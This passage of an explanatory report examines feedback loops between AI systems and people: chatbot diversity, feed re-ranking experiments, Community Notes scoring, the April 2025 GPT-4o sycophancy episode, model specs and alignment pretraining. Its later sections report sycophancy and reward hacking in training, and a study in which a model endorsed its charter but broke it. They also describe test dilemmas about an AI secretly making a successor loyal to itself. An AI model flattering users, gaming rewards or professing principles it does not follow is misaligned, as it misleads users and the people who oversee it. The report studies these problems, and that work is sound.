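Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If the smallest shared cluster is always the whole tree, T/S is 1 and diversity is 1. If the cluster always has 1,000 concepts, diversity is 0.5. Diversity is also about 0.5 if one pair in a thousand is identical and the rest are completely unrelated. The measure is therefore very sensitive to repetition, and a few people who keep sending the same request could lower it. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated requests and also tried other measures, which gave broadly similar results.

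The researchers examined three dates on which the site changed models, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three. The result was consistent across measures for the GPT-4 update and the first GPT-3.5 update, but ambiguous for the second. Over the whole period, diversity fell among users of GPT-4. Among users of GPT-3.5, it fell when they counted all concepts but rose for concepts about values, which matter most for the lock-in hypothesis.

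These trends could reflect a change in who was using the site. To check this, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for language, time, length of conversation and other differences. Updates were linked to lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.07. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they couldn't rule out every other cause of the drops.

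Even firmer results would show only that people write differently to a different model, which is one part of the loop. An update changes how a model answers, and people's next messages respond to those answers. For example, a model that gives longer replies about abortion law may draw more follow-up questions on the subject. Diversity would then fall even if the new model had learned nothing from its users and their beliefs hadn't changed. Qiu and colleagues also had to assume that conversations on this site resembled the ones OpenAI trained on.

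### Why clean data may not be enough

Developers who worry about model collapse, the decline in models trained on earlier models' output, can try to filter machine-written text out of their data. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that this would miss the part of the feedback loop that runs through people. If chatbots influence how people decide, write and speak, data recorded from people already contains that influence. Filtering out machine-written text can't reveal what those people would have said without chatbots.

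A 2024 podcast transcript in which the host says "delve" contains no machine-written text, so even a perfect filter for such text would keep it. Collecting data only from people who never use chatbots might not remove chatbots' influence either. In a simple simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a word favoured by one well-connected source also spread to people who had no direct contact with that source.

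People may also change their behaviour because they know a machine is learning from them. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers because they wanted to teach it fairness. They kept doing so later, when no AI was involved. A developer who trained on their choices would therefore be using data from people who were stricter than usual because they thought they were training an AI.

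Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno are right that filtering can't restore independence, but we can't infer from this how much independence people have lost. In the experiment with moving dots, people took on between a tenth and a fifth of the algorithm's error, and the rest of their judgement was still their own. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say there is not yet enough evidence to know how often people act on a chatbot's advice with little checking. They also list things that could reduce the tendency towards uniformity, such as culturally diverse models, varied prompts and users who distrust algorithms. They say the effect of training a model on its own users' more uniform output has not been studied.

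### A trial that could settle it

Qiu and colleagues call for randomised trials, either by companies with their own chatbots or by outside researchers, who could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers. The usual kind of trial, which gives some users a different version, would not be enough. If everyone's conversations go into training the same next model, the users in both halves of the trial influence it. To test the whole loop, researchers would have to assign whole groups of people at random and give each group its own copy of a model. A design with three kinds of group could separate the loop from ordinary influence:

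| Kind of group | Chatbot | Data for each round of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | Own copy | The group's latest conversations and ratings |
| One-way influence | Own copy | The same amount of data from before the trial |
| Comparison | None | |

Comparing the second and third kinds of group would show the effect of using a chatbot at all, and comparing the first and second would show what the loop adds. Researchers would measure how people speak, write and judge without the chatbot's help, both during the trial and a month after it ends. Halfway through the trial, they could give everyone strong new evidence on some of the questions. If people in the closed-loop groups changed their minds less than the others, that would be a sign of lock-in.

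The trial would need several rounds of retraining to estimate the gain, because loops with very different gains look similar at first. It would also need dozens of groups, because members of a group share a model, so their results are not independent.

Outside researchers could afford this with small open models, but their participants would probably keep using ordinary chatbots. The researchers could reduce this interference by choosing topics that other chatbots have no information about, such as a fictional town's dispute over a bridge. People care less about a fictional bridge than about their religion or politics, so a loop that easily changed their minds about the bridge might have much less effect on those beliefs.

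## Can feeds be re-ranked towards better outcomes?

Researchers have re-ranked the feeds of thousands of real users, but so far this has made the users feel only slightly warmer towards political opponents. Some changes also made social media less pleasant to use, and one seems to have harmed people's mental health.

### What engineers can change

A ranking system scores each post by combining predictions, called signals. Engineers can change the signals or their weights. They can change the pool of posts the system chooses from, for example by adding news. They can also give users controls, such as a choice between several feeds.

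Platforms already use some signals other than engagement. *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists surveys and moderation algorithms among them. To use a survey in ranking, a platform can ask a small share of users whether a post was worth their time, then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer.

In the earlier invented example, a provocative post outranked a pleasant one by 0.35 to 0.20. Suppose 30% of users would call the pleasant post worth their time, against 10% for the provocative one. If these predicted answers are added to the scores with a weight of 1, the pleasant post wins by 0.50 to 0.45, but with a weight of 0.5 the provocative post still wins, by 0.40 to 0.35. So a platform can survey its users sincerely and still show them much the same feed if it gives their answers too little weight.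 Facebook's 2018 ranking change, for instance, drew on a survey of users and still did harm.

Surveys also record only what each person wants for themselves. Someone who enjoys insults aimed at the other party can honestly call them worth their time, and in the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking by stated preference did little to reduce such attacks. Stanford HAI proposes adding signals for the interests of society. Engineers would take a measure that social scientists have tested, such as support for partisan violence, and turn it into instructions for a language model to rate posts. They would check the model's ratings against people's, then add the model's ratings to the ranking formula.

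Somebody still has to choose which values to include. User controls would let each person make part of that choice, but very few people change default settings, so the default feed matters most.

### How bridging works in Community Notes

The best-known working example of bridging is Community Notes on X, which selects corrections rather than ranking posts. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

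The formula dates from *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper named after the programme's original title:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The rater term measures how lenient a person is. The system receives no information about anyone's politics. An algorithm looks for the terms and viewpoint scores that best reproduce all the ratings, and people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint scores. The note term is the helpfulness that neither leniency nor shared viewpoint can explain.

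As an example with invented numbers, suppose left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1, all raters are equally lenient, and the overall mean is 0.4. X requires a note term of at least 0.40.

| | Partisan note | Note both sides find helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average rating from the right | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.4 | 0 |
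| Note term | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

For a left-wing rater of the partisan note, the formula gives 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + (−1 × −0.4) = 0.9. For a right-wing rater, the product is negative and the result is 0.1. If 80% of the raters are left-wing, the note's average rating rises to 0.74, which would win most votes, but the extra approval from the same side leaves its note term at 0.1.

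The real algorithm also holds every note term close to zero until enough people have rated the note. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that this is like starting each note with about nine extra average ratings. The note that both sides like would score only 0.26 after 10 ratings, and would need 36 to reach 0.40. The rule stops a handful of friends from getting a note published, but it also delays good notes. It can even lower a note's score when someone who calls almost everything helpful rates it "helpful", because the formula already predicted that rating.

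The threshold of 0.40 has not changed since 2022. A note's viewpoint score must now also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note must pass several other checks. In November 2025 X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still gives each rater only one viewpoint score, to avoid fitting the model to noise. A single score cannot fully describe people divided over two unrelated issues, so a note may appeal to both sides on one issue but not on the other.

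### Good corrections that come late

*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,074 posts from spring 2023 on which someone had proposed a note. X eventually showed a note on 6,753 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted mix of posts that had spread in the same way but never got a visible note.

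| Measure | Fall after the note appeared | Fall over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 45.7% | 11.4% |
| Likes | 43.5% | 13.0% |
| Replies | 22.9% | 7.3% |
| Views | 14.0% | 5.7% |

The columns differ because the notes arrive late. If a note nearly halves later reposts but reduces the total by only 11%, about three quarters of the reposts must have happened before it appeared.

Most notes never appear. Laprevotte counts 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, of which X published 91,670 (11%). *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme's first four years, cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never showed one.

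AI has made it much quicker to write notes. Eight bots now write half of X's notes, according to Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, and DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X itself runs the six that dominate. But people still have to rate the notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that submissions rose by 59% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%, which implies that the total number of ratings rose by only about 3%. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of AI-written notes, the notes that people eventually rated helpful took a median of six to seven and a half hours to reach that rating, whether AI or people had written them.

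Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those behind five notes that X has already published. In a replay of past ratings, this rule added 35,945 notes. Randomly chosen raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's own rule had published. When both rules published a note, the new rule typically did so 54 minutes sooner. The new rule was also easier to abuse, since five coordinated accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4.0% under X's rule alone. Some of the delay under X's rule therefore protects against manipulation.

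Platforms can also try to reach people who saw a post before its note appeared. Meta notifies some people who had reposted or commented on the post, according to its guide, *Community Notes*. X was working on similar alerts in July 2026, according to *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* (Mehrotra, 2026). Meta's notes do not affect how widely a post can spread, so they reduce its reach only if readers choose not to share it.

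### Moving hostile posts up or down

In a 2025 *Science* paper, Piccardi and colleagues evaluated whole feeds using the kind of signal that Stanford HAI describes. In the summer of 2024, they recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model before they saw it. The model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. About a tenth of the average feed was hostile by this definition.

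The study lasted ten days, and the researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, they then pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. In a separate experiment, they added about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the user's own politics, an increase of 23%. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study.

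| Difference from the control group, on 100-point scales | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, asked afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

About three quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their use of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes had no significant effect on how often people visited X, liked posts or reposted them. Hostile posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones, so a platform might lose little by ranking hostile posts lower.

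Each effect on warmth in the later survey only just reached statistical significance, but they are more convincing together because warmth changed in opposite directions in two separate groups. If warmth depended only on the number of hostile posts, removing 91% of them should have had about four times the effect of adding 23%, yet the estimated effects were closer in size than that. The added posts may have been unusually prominent, or the true effects may differ more than these imprecise estimates suggest. The differences in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and a week of altered feeds can't show whether the changes in warmth would have lasted.

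### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings for much longer in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They chose three through a competition among researchers and selected the other two themselves. Their browser extension altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, from the weeks before the 2024 American presidential election until early 2025. Their analysis includes 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

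| Ranking | What it changed | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
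| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

As part of the combined result, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the two degrees in the earlier X experiment, but the measures differ. The two degrees came entirely from people feeling warmer towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5 degrees came from people feeling cooler towards their own.

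The researchers equate their effect with two and a half years of rising polarisation, because Americans' gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year. In standard deviations, the effect looks smaller, equal to about one year of the forty-year rise that Cunningham cites. Both comparisons are inexact because they use different measures.

The result is consistent with the Facebook experiments of 2020, which found no effect but could easily have missed one this small. The organisers' account, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests instead that the new rankings worked because they promoted different content. That may be right, but the experiments were too imprecise to show it.

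The other results were mixed. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Their trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side and support for partisan violence did not detectably change.

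"Add News" reduced polarisation the most, but it also worsened people's experiences the most, by 0.068 standard deviations. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarisation by almost as much without significantly worsening experiences, which makes it the more attractive choice for a platform, but the differences between the rankings could be due to chance. "Diverse Approval" was the closest to bridging in the Community Notes sense, although it used a model's predictions of what each party would like instead of real ratings. It had no significant effect on polarisation and reduced time on X.

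### How far to trust a small effect

The polarisation result would be weak evidence by itself. Stray and colleagues had named ten primary outcomes in advance. If the rankings had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one reaching the usual significance threshold. The result is more credible because polarisation was the main target of four of the five rankings, all five estimates pointed towards less of it, and the X experiment had already found something similar. However, the extension also put a single survey question in people's feeds each week, and the organisers report no effects on the answers. In the X experiment, in-feed answers had shown effects at least as large as those in the final survey.

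Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered the final survey. Similar shares dropped out of each group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but it covers only people willing to keep a research extension on their computer for months. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and the average effect might differ on a platform with more conservative users.

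The extension also worked only on desktop computers. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use there, but their phones still showed the ordinary feeds, which probably made the measured effect smaller. If someone did half their browsing on a phone, and the effect was proportional to the share of their feed that changed, changing the phone feed too would double the effect.

### What people lost when toxic posts disappeared

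In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding toxic content made people feel worse. Their browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if a classifier predicted that at least a third of human raters would call them toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people from a discussion. Toxic items fell from 7.8% of what people saw to almost nothing. Some of the control group saw everything, while others had a similar amount of content hidden at random.

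After six weeks, people with the filter had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, by 0.15 standard deviations. On standard questionnaires, anxiety rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression by 1.0 out of 27. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random content had no such effect, so the loss of toxic posts was probably the cause. The difference was still there six weeks later. The results were similar in both rounds, during the 2024 election campaign and in the summer of 2025.

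The researchers think people lost a sense of social presence, the feeling that others are around and involved in the same things. An uncle's bad-tempered post about the election is unpleasant, but it also tells his niece what he cares about and what is going on in his life. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm to mental health was larger for people with more posts from personal accounts in their feeds, and close to zero for those who mostly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships.

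The effect also varied by political affiliation, at 0.19 standard deviations for Democrats, 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for independents. Most of the hidden political posts that took a clear side favoured the user's own party, so the filter may have left people feeling that fewer others shared their views. People also rated themselves less favourably compared with others, perhaps because they saw others behave badly less often.

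The experiment was small, and its main analysis included 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled. The explanation is less certain than the effect on symptoms, because the researchers added questions about loneliness only after the first round's six-week survey. The finding is also hard to reconcile with earlier experiments in which people who left Facebook for several weeks felt slightly better. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that leaving a platform removes many things at once, including unflattering comparisons with other people's lives, and that the benefits may outweigh the loss of company.

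Moving toxic posts down may be safer than hiding them, since people can still find them by scrolling, but nobody has compared the two methods directly. In the X experiment, people felt less angry while reading when hostile posts were lower in their feeds. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no effect on well-being, but it used a general well-being questionnaire instead of clinical scales. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest covering toxic posts with a label and letting users decide whether to look, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions. They studied only readers, and hiding abuse may still help the people it targets.

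### If a whole platform changed

A small effect can matter if it reaches enough people and lasts. Other attempts to reduce polarisation, such as quizzes or conversations with opponents, narrow the gap in warmth by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect usually fades. A new ranking that narrowed the gap by 1.5 degrees for 100 million people would have nearly 28 times the total effect of such a programme reaching one million. A platform could also keep the ranking running indefinitely.

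Side effects also reach more people as the audience grows. If the toxicity filter affected other users as it did those in the experiment, it would push about 121,000 more users per million over the threshold for moderate symptoms. A platform that tested only for polarisation would not detect this.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a whole platform adopted their rankings. This would change feeds on phones too, and it would make each user's friends less polarised, so those friends might share less hostile material. It would also give journalists, politicians and other popular accounts a reason to write differently. This is plausible because political parties told Facebook that they had become more negative after its 2018 change. If they gave up a style they believed in so that they could keep their audience, they might return to it for the same reason.

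Browser-extension experiments can't test this, because 9,386 people spread across three huge platforms are too few for a senator or a newspaper to notice.

Evidence on whether Community Notes change how corrected users post is mixed. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* describes studies in which people who received notes posted less often and wrote more thoughtfully afterwards. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports the opposing result. It also found that reposts of these users' later posts fell in the first week, but not significantly over four weeks as a whole. A note therefore gave them little lasting reason to change, whereas a new ranking formula would affect the audience for everything they wrote.

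People who post might also adapt to the classifier without becoming more constructive. Stray and colleagues dropped a component meant to detect nuance because it mostly responded to comment length. Nobody had a reason to exploit that flaw in an experiment, but if a whole platform had used the component, people trying to reach a large audience would have learned to write longer comments.

Members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that would let users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, choose or create feeds of this kind. The people who choose a calmer feed may be those who need it least. But if enough people choose one, researchers could see whether people with popular accounts start writing for that audience, which they couldn't learn from any browser extension.

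## Can the training of chatbots be changed to weaken the loop?

Developers who want to weaken a chatbot's feedback loop have to change how they train it, because it has no list of posts to re-rank. They can change what they reward, the written standard they train it to follow, how much its answers vary, or the text it first learns from. Some of these changes reduce the push, which here means a slant that every user gets. Others reduce the gain, which here means how far an answer echoes the user's own view.

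### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff had noticed a problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

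OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. In reinforcement learning, developers combine several scores for each answer, such as scores for correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

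An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. A candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while an agreeable answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. Two changes each raise the weight on thumbs ratings by 0.4. A team that tested each change separately would find no problem, because the candid answer would still win by 0.90 to 0.82. With both changes, the agreeable answer wins by 1.14 to 1.10.

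OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later admitted this was "the wrong call".

User approval therefore affected the outcome twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release the model. A company could remove thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training and still get a chatbot that flatters users, if it chose between finished models by user preference. The news recommenders that Krueger and colleagues simulated drifted through this kind of selection, although none of the recommenders planned ahead.

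OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when trials with users go well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The tests seem a better safeguard than this change in weighting. Somebody who has come to rely on a flattering chatbot may be satisfied with it for months, and Carroll and colleagues showed that a system planning further ahead can have a stronger incentive to change its user. OpenAI also said it would let users choose among several default personalities, which helps people who dislike flattery but not those who enjoy it.

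Rewarding agreement less during training mainly lowers the loop's gain. In the earlier example of one user and a sycophantic chatbot, based on the lock-in model by Qiu and colleagues, the gain was 1.2. If retraining halved the weight the chatbot gave the user's view, the gain would fall to 0.6, and their conversation could no longer drive both towards certainty.

### Flattery that users like

Sycophancy continued after that update was withdrawn. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic's study of its own chatbot. Claude behaved sycophantically in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions among those it examined. The figures can't be compared with the rates Cheng and colleagues found in 2025, because the two studies counted different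 things. But the pattern is worrying, since people with such questions may have little to go on except the chatbot's opinion.

A company that corrects this could lose users. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more inclined to return to a chatbot that approved of them, and OpenAI's trial users liked a model that the company later had to withdraw. Neither result shows how many people would leave a more candid chatbot. Still, a company that relies on user trials will see any loss of users straight away, but its data will not show any benefit to users' judgement or marriages.

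### Two written standards

Companies also write down how their models should behave and train towards that description. OpenAI's version is called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised it around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should also approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask it to argue from a particular perspective, but it should not assume they want this just because it thinks they would like to hear it. A model that followed this rule could still guess a user's politics but would not adjust its answers to match.

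The Spec also addresses Gail's problem, that her earlier and later selves wanted different things from a video site. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against two opposite mistakes, optimising for "immediate approval" and privately deciding what somebody "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but the decision stays with the user. A chatbot can do this more easily than a feed, because it can ask the user what they want. But asking isn't neutral, since the chatbot chooses which considerations to raise.

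Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) goes further on influence at scale. It asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks with so many people that a nudge from it could affect society far more than the same nudge from one person. OpenAI's closest equivalent is among the "red-line principles" in its *Model Spec* (2025), which rule out using its models for manipulation at scale. Mowshowitz reports that these did not change in 2026. They restrict people who set out to manipulate others, whereas Anthropic's passage also covers influence that nobody intended. Unintended influence matters more for the feedback loop, since even the chatbots that Rahman and colleagues told not to recommend anything briefly shifted people's values.

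Mowshowitz sees a broader difference: OpenAI writes rules for action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. He thinks this difference has grown because OpenAI dropped or played down guidance such as "love humanity" and "be curious" when it retired its advice on style. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The public constitution that Huang and colleagues tested had much the same weakness.

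Both documents aim to weaken the loop by making the chatbot follow the user less and the user depend on the chatbot less. But a standard that applies to hundreds of millions of conversations also influences users, because every answer leans towards whatever the standard's writers consider balanced. Writing the standard is easy compared with getting a model to follow it and dealing with users who wanted agreement and didn't get it.

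### Reciting a rule and following it

OpenAI has admitted that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America. The GPT-4o episode had already shown that the gap could be wide, because the model was sycophantic even though the Spec of the time explicitly discouraged it.

Asking a model about its principles is a poor way to find out whether it follows them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an invented world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. The AI could follow a charter, which assigns work by qualifications and whose turn it is, or simply hire the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained a model on 190 million tokens (words and word fragments) of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the crew the charter required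 was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

Next, they repeated the training but replaced 164 of the practice examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model now followed the charter 13% of the time, but in ordinary conversation it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then hired the cheaper crew.

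If chatbots behave like this, a small amount of late training that rewards flattery could undo the effect of a great deal of text about respecting people's independence, and the chatbot would still describe its principles correctly. The experiment used an invented world and mostly one training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect that the leading companies have better methods. Even so, it is a good reason to test chatbots on cases where the written standard conflicts with what the user would approve of.

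### Rewarding answers that are good and different

The usual rewards also make a model's answers more alike. If one joke about programming scores slightly higher than the others, training keeps making that joke more likely, until nearly everyone who asks for one gets it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes DARLING, a method with a reward that counteracts this.

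For each request, the model writes several answers, and a second program judges which of them mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. The method multiplies this by the answer's quality score:

reward = quality × diversity

Suppose the model writes four jokes, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the three other jokes, so its diversity is 2/3, while the other two jokes each have a diversity of 1. If a bug joke has a quality score of 0.9 and one of the others has 0.7, multiplying quality by diversity gives rewards of 0.6 and 0.7. Training therefore reinforces the less common joke more, although it is slightly worse. An incoherent joke with a quality of 0.1 would get a reward of at most 0.1, however unusual it was.

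An answer's reward falls as the answer becomes more common. In a set of eight answers, one that appears once keeps its full quality score, one that appears four times keeps 4/7 of it, and one that appears all eight times gets nothing. This weakens the training process's tendency to make a favourite answer more and more frequent.

Li and colleagues trained two models from Meta's Llama family on 10,000 requests from real users. In the table, the preference rate is how often GPT-4o picked the model's answer over a reference model's.

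| Training | Smaller model: distinct answers | Smaller model: preference rate | Larger model: distinct answers | Larger model: preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Reward for quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Reward for quality × diversity | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Before this training, the larger model answered "Amazon" all four times it was asked for a single place to shop for a leather wallet. Afterwards it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy. DARLING also beat ordinary training on competition mathematics, by 2 to 4 percentage points with one attempt at each problem and by 8 to 10 points with 128 attempts. Variety probably helped there because a model that tries several approaches in training finds more that work.

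So training can increase variety without reducing quality, at least as judged by another AI. The method needs a good measure of difference. When the researchers counted distinct phrases instead of distinct meanings in the mathematics training, the model learned to earn the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. The method also needs quality scores that punish errors severely. If seven of eight answers name the right capital city with a quality of 0.9, each gets a reward of only 0.9 × 1/7 = 0.13. A single wrong answer with a quality of 0.2 would get a higher reward, 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. In mathematics a wrong answer scores zero, which avoids the problem, but a preference model may not score wrong answers about history or medicine that low.

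None of these experiments measured what people write. Training that rewards different meanings should help users who ask for things like story ideas, because two people who ask the same question would more often get different answers. Chatbots would then steer users less strongly towards the same ideas. The training would do less for people who ask a chatbot to polish their prose, because a polished text is supposed to keep its meaning, and the reward gives the model no reason to preserve a writer's rhythm or vocabulary.

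The method also cannot supply what a model never learned. The Science and Technology Daily article by 刘 describes a study in which autocomplete made Indian participants write more like Americans, with bland, generic accounts of festivals such as Diwali. Even with the method, a model could give eight different accounts that are all bland. The same article mentions a remedy from researchers at Meta and MIT that requires no retraining. The model first identifies the kind of task and then picks instructions that encourage suitable variety.

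### What stories about AI teach it

Culture also influences chatbots through the text they are first trained on, which includes a lot about AI. Much of it is alarming, from films about murderous computers to research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. In 2025 the researcher Alex Turner suggested that such writing could be self-fulfilling. If a model is trained on many accounts of AIs seizing power and is then told to act as an AI assistant, it may predict that an assistant would seize power, and act accordingly.

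*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One version learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text, but with documents about AI, around 9% of the total, replaced by other text. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, such as news reports and film plots, in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

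The researchers then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first column of results, but not those in the second.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
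|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the models choose better, which supports Turner's hypothesis. Adding bad examples did little, perhaps because the web already contains so many. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect. Many of them described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it, so the model learned about both the option and the refusal. These results suggest that novelists don't need to stop writing about harmful AI, as long as models are also trained on text about AI that behaves well.

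A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that much of the effect came from documents that closely resembled the test questions. The improvement in the second column was almost as large, which partly addresses this concern. But those questions also came from writing about AI safety. Choosing between two given options is also much easier than behaving well through a week of work.

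### What later training leaves

Chatbots go through much more training before anyone uses them. After Tice and colleagues trained their models to hold conversations and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on extra stories of bad AIs did better than the ordinary one, so any harm from those stories had not lasted.

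Results from larger models are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of the experiment on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after it was trained to reason. Baines and colleagues cite a more positive result from Anthropic, in which documents about Claude's constitution improved its behaviour on unfamiliar tasks and some of the improvement remained after reinforcement learning. In their own experiments, documents describing two charter rules that never came up in the practice examples raised compliance with those rules from 19% to 53% in one model, but only from 26% to 37% in another.

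If later training can easily erase good lessons from early text, it can probably erase bad ones too. That would weaken the loop that Kulveit and colleagues feared, in which a chatbot misbehaves, people write about it, and the next model learns from what they wrote. In these experiments the loop's gain looks well below 1, since even billions of extra tokens about misbehaving AIs had only a small effect, which later training removed. The loop could be stronger for traits that later training doesn't target, such as a slight political slant.

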